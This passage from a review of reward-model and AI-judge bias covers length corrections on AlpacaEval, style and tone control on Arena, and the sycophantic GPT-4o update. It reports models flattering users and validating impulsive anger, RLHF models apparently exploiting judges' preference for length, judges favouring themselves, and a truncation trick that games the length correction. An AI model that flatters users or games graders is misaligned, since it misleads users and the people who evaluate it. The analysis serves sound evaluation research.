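### Published remedies

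Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models by having each model pick the best of several answers. One was the local regression on length from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. Across all answers to a set of everyday requests, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04.

But choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four of the newer reward models preferred shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than it had been before. On school mathematics problems, all five corrected reward models preferred longer answers. Correlations across prompts can differ from correlations within a prompt because some prompts need longer answers than others. A correction fitted across prompts mixes that difference with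 the reward model's preference between answers to the same prompt.

The effects on quality were mixed. The win rate on everyday requests fell below the original in two cases and rose above it in two others, and math accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. The other correction, in which Fein and colleagues removed a feature's direction from the activations, still improved results for four of the five reward models.

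The researchers reviewed 30 published remedies, including these two. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, either in the original work or in the new tests. Another 12 improved the quality of a policy's answers, but their developers had not tracked a stated list of other spurious features. For the remaining 13, the developers had not measured the change in a policy's quality.

None of the 30 studies therefore met the paper's standard for showing that a bias was gone and not replaced. This doesn't mean that the remedies failed, because the standard is new and strict, and the 12 with measured improvements may well be useful even if they shifted some other feature. But none of the 30 studies measured the confidence of a trained policy, so they could not have detected the kind of change seen in the length-penalty experiment.

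## What has been observed in public leaderboards and released products

Leaderboards and released products show whether the biases found in experiments matter in ordinary use. They are weaker evidence about causes, because developers often change several things at once and publish no comparison that isolates each change.

### How AlpacaEval rewarded length

AlpacaEval was a widely used early leaderboard with an AI judge. Each model answered 805 everyday instructions, and the judge compared its answers with those of a baseline model. In the version that became standard, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gave a probability that the evaluated model's answer was better, and the model's win rate was the average of these probabilities. The developers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people in their data also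 tended to prefer longer answers.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model could gain just by writing more. They prompted models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. Claude 2.1, a much weaker model by this measure, scored 24.4% with the detailed prompt, which ranked it above GPT-4 Turbo with the concise prompt.

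### Estimating the win rate at equal length

To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P(model beats baseline) = σ( a + φ × tanh(d / s) + c × h )

Here, a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the length of its answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. The last term adjusts for the instruction's difficulty, h, and c is how much the model's advantage depends on that difficulty.

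The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with d set to zero. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline on every instruction (a and c are zero), its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. The regression predicts a win rate of σ(0.76), or 68%, which falls to 50% when d is set to zero.

The table shows win rates before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
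|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of Mixtral's variation but left Claude 2.1 with a gap of 12 points between concise and detailed answers. The regression can't show whether that gap reflects better content or an incomplete correction.

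The length correction also created a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted many more wins at equal length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ, the length coefficient, brought it down to 12.2% and barely affected honest entries.

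### What the correction did to the ranking

Most commercial models rose in the rankings because they wrote shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places. A Mistral model that Snorkel had tuned with DPO fell eight places, and its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its answers were more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 GPT-4.

The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's preference for length. But it doesn't show that anyone deliberately optimized for the leaderboard, because training with a reward model that had learned to favour length, like those in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, would have produced the same pattern.

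The corrected ranking was also closer to the one based on human votes at Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, it suggests that GPT-4 rewarded length more than people did. Arena did not yet correct its ranking for length, so if people had preferred length just as strongly, removing GPT-4's preference entirely should have made the two rankings less similar.

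The order of five models stayed the same when Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. But Mistral Large also scored three of the other models 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so self-preference can explain only part of the 13-point difference.

AlpacaEval is now mainly of historical interest. A copy of its leaderboard page lists a GPT-4 preview from November 2023 as both baseline and judge, and includes a warning that the judge may favour models fine-tuned on its outputs. An undated entry in beam's software directory, *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, lists the project as stale, with no code changes for about a year.

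### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by people's votes, so its results show whether people share the judges' tastes. It fits Bradley-Terry scores to those votes. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method, which adds four features to the formula:

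P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The β values are the models' scores. Each z measures how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text or lists, and each γ measures how much that difference affects votes. For length, the calculation divides the difference by the two answers' combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. All models share the same γ values, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model.

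With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Length had the largest effect on people's votes on Arena, far more than the formatting features. In Soumik's controlled tests of five AI judges, formatting had a larger effect than length on four. The two results aren't directly comparable, because longer answers on Arena may also have better content. For example, Li and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it more accurate. They therefore describe their analysis as observational and propose randomised trials.

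Voters' style preferences seem to persist over time and appear in more than one group of voters. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports that the estimated style effects were fairly stable over that period. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also reports strong preferences for length and formatting on another voting platform, which adjusts for loading time as well.

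### Tone, and a model tuned for votes

Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tone categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. These are raw win rates, so they include any difference in quality between the models that tend to use each tone.

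After Arena adjusted for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the Llama entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena changed its policies and added the publicly released version of the model to the leaderboard.

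A developer can raise a model's rank by appealing to voters' tastes, much as training against an AI judge can teach a model to appeal to the judge's. Replacing the AI judge with people therefore does not remove that incentive. Style control reduces the reward for the features it measures, but a model could still gain from others, such as flattery.

### Bias from position and earlier answers

People's votes also show biases that researchers usually study in AI judges. From March 2026, Arena turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the resulting votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each effect to its ranking formula.

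The second effect resembles family preference, but it may not depend on voters recognising a company's style, because a model might write better answers when the conversation so far contains text like its own. In the 2025 data, LMArena found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the preceding answer came from another Gemini model. Neither analysis distinguishes between better answers and voters' preference for consistency.

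On 22 November 2026, Arena's creative-writing ranking included 425 models and about 1.5 million votes (Arena, 2026). Arena publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without style control. In August 2025, it made the version without style control the default for search, because style affected votes differently there. A style correction estimated from ordinary chat may therefore be wrong for another kind of task.

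### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit this behavior and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reported that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI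 believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards it. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

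The added signal came from people's ratings, so the episode is evidence of a flawed reward rather than a flawed AI judge. It shows that optimising an imperfect proxy can change a widely used product. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with and without each change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

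### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

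The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both measured much the same thing. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and the trial. A reference judge that misses the same errors as the training judge is a weak check for the same reason.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In an earlier post, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they don't show whether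 the new process worked.

### How developers describe and check their graders

OpenAI's longer account also states that its reward signals are meant to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its published guidelines, and whether users like them. It does not state which signals came from AI graders or how well any such grader agreed with people, so readers can't use it to estimate the effect of AI judges on ChatGPT.

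LMArena uses an AI model to sort prompts into categories. In 2025, it replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 in this role, and the share of prompts labelled as instruction-following fell sharply. LMArena had compared the candidates' labels with those from four other AI models, counting a prompt as belonging to a category if at least two of the four put it there. DeepSeek's labels for whether a prompt was hard matched this combined label on 77% of prompts, and it found only 60% of the prompts whose combined label was hard. These figures measure agreement with other AI models, so they can't reveal mistakes that all the models share.

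On 12 October 2026, Arena also began using an AI judge to decide whether an agent's command-line operations had failed. The previous rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. Many models' scores shifted, but Arena changed the scoring formula at the same time, so the shifts do not measure the judge's effect. In its changelog, Arena calls the new method more accurate but gives no error rate.

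Google published guidance on auditing AI judges in October 2026, according to the trade publication IT Brief. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes three parts:

- Score the same output several times. Large differences suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
- Use separate judges for separate criteria, and run at least two different models on the same output to spot disagreements.

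The second part guards against lenient judges, whose raw agreement with experts looks high when most test answers are acceptable. The third part should help when fluent writing or neat formatting influences accuracy scores. Agreement between models is less reassuring, because even judges from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The guidance, as Lagonsin reports it, lists verbosity and position bias among the problems but includes no test that changes only an answer's length or position. A judge that consistently prefers long answers would pass the repetition check. It could also do well in the comparison with experts if the experts share that preference, as Arena's voters seem to.
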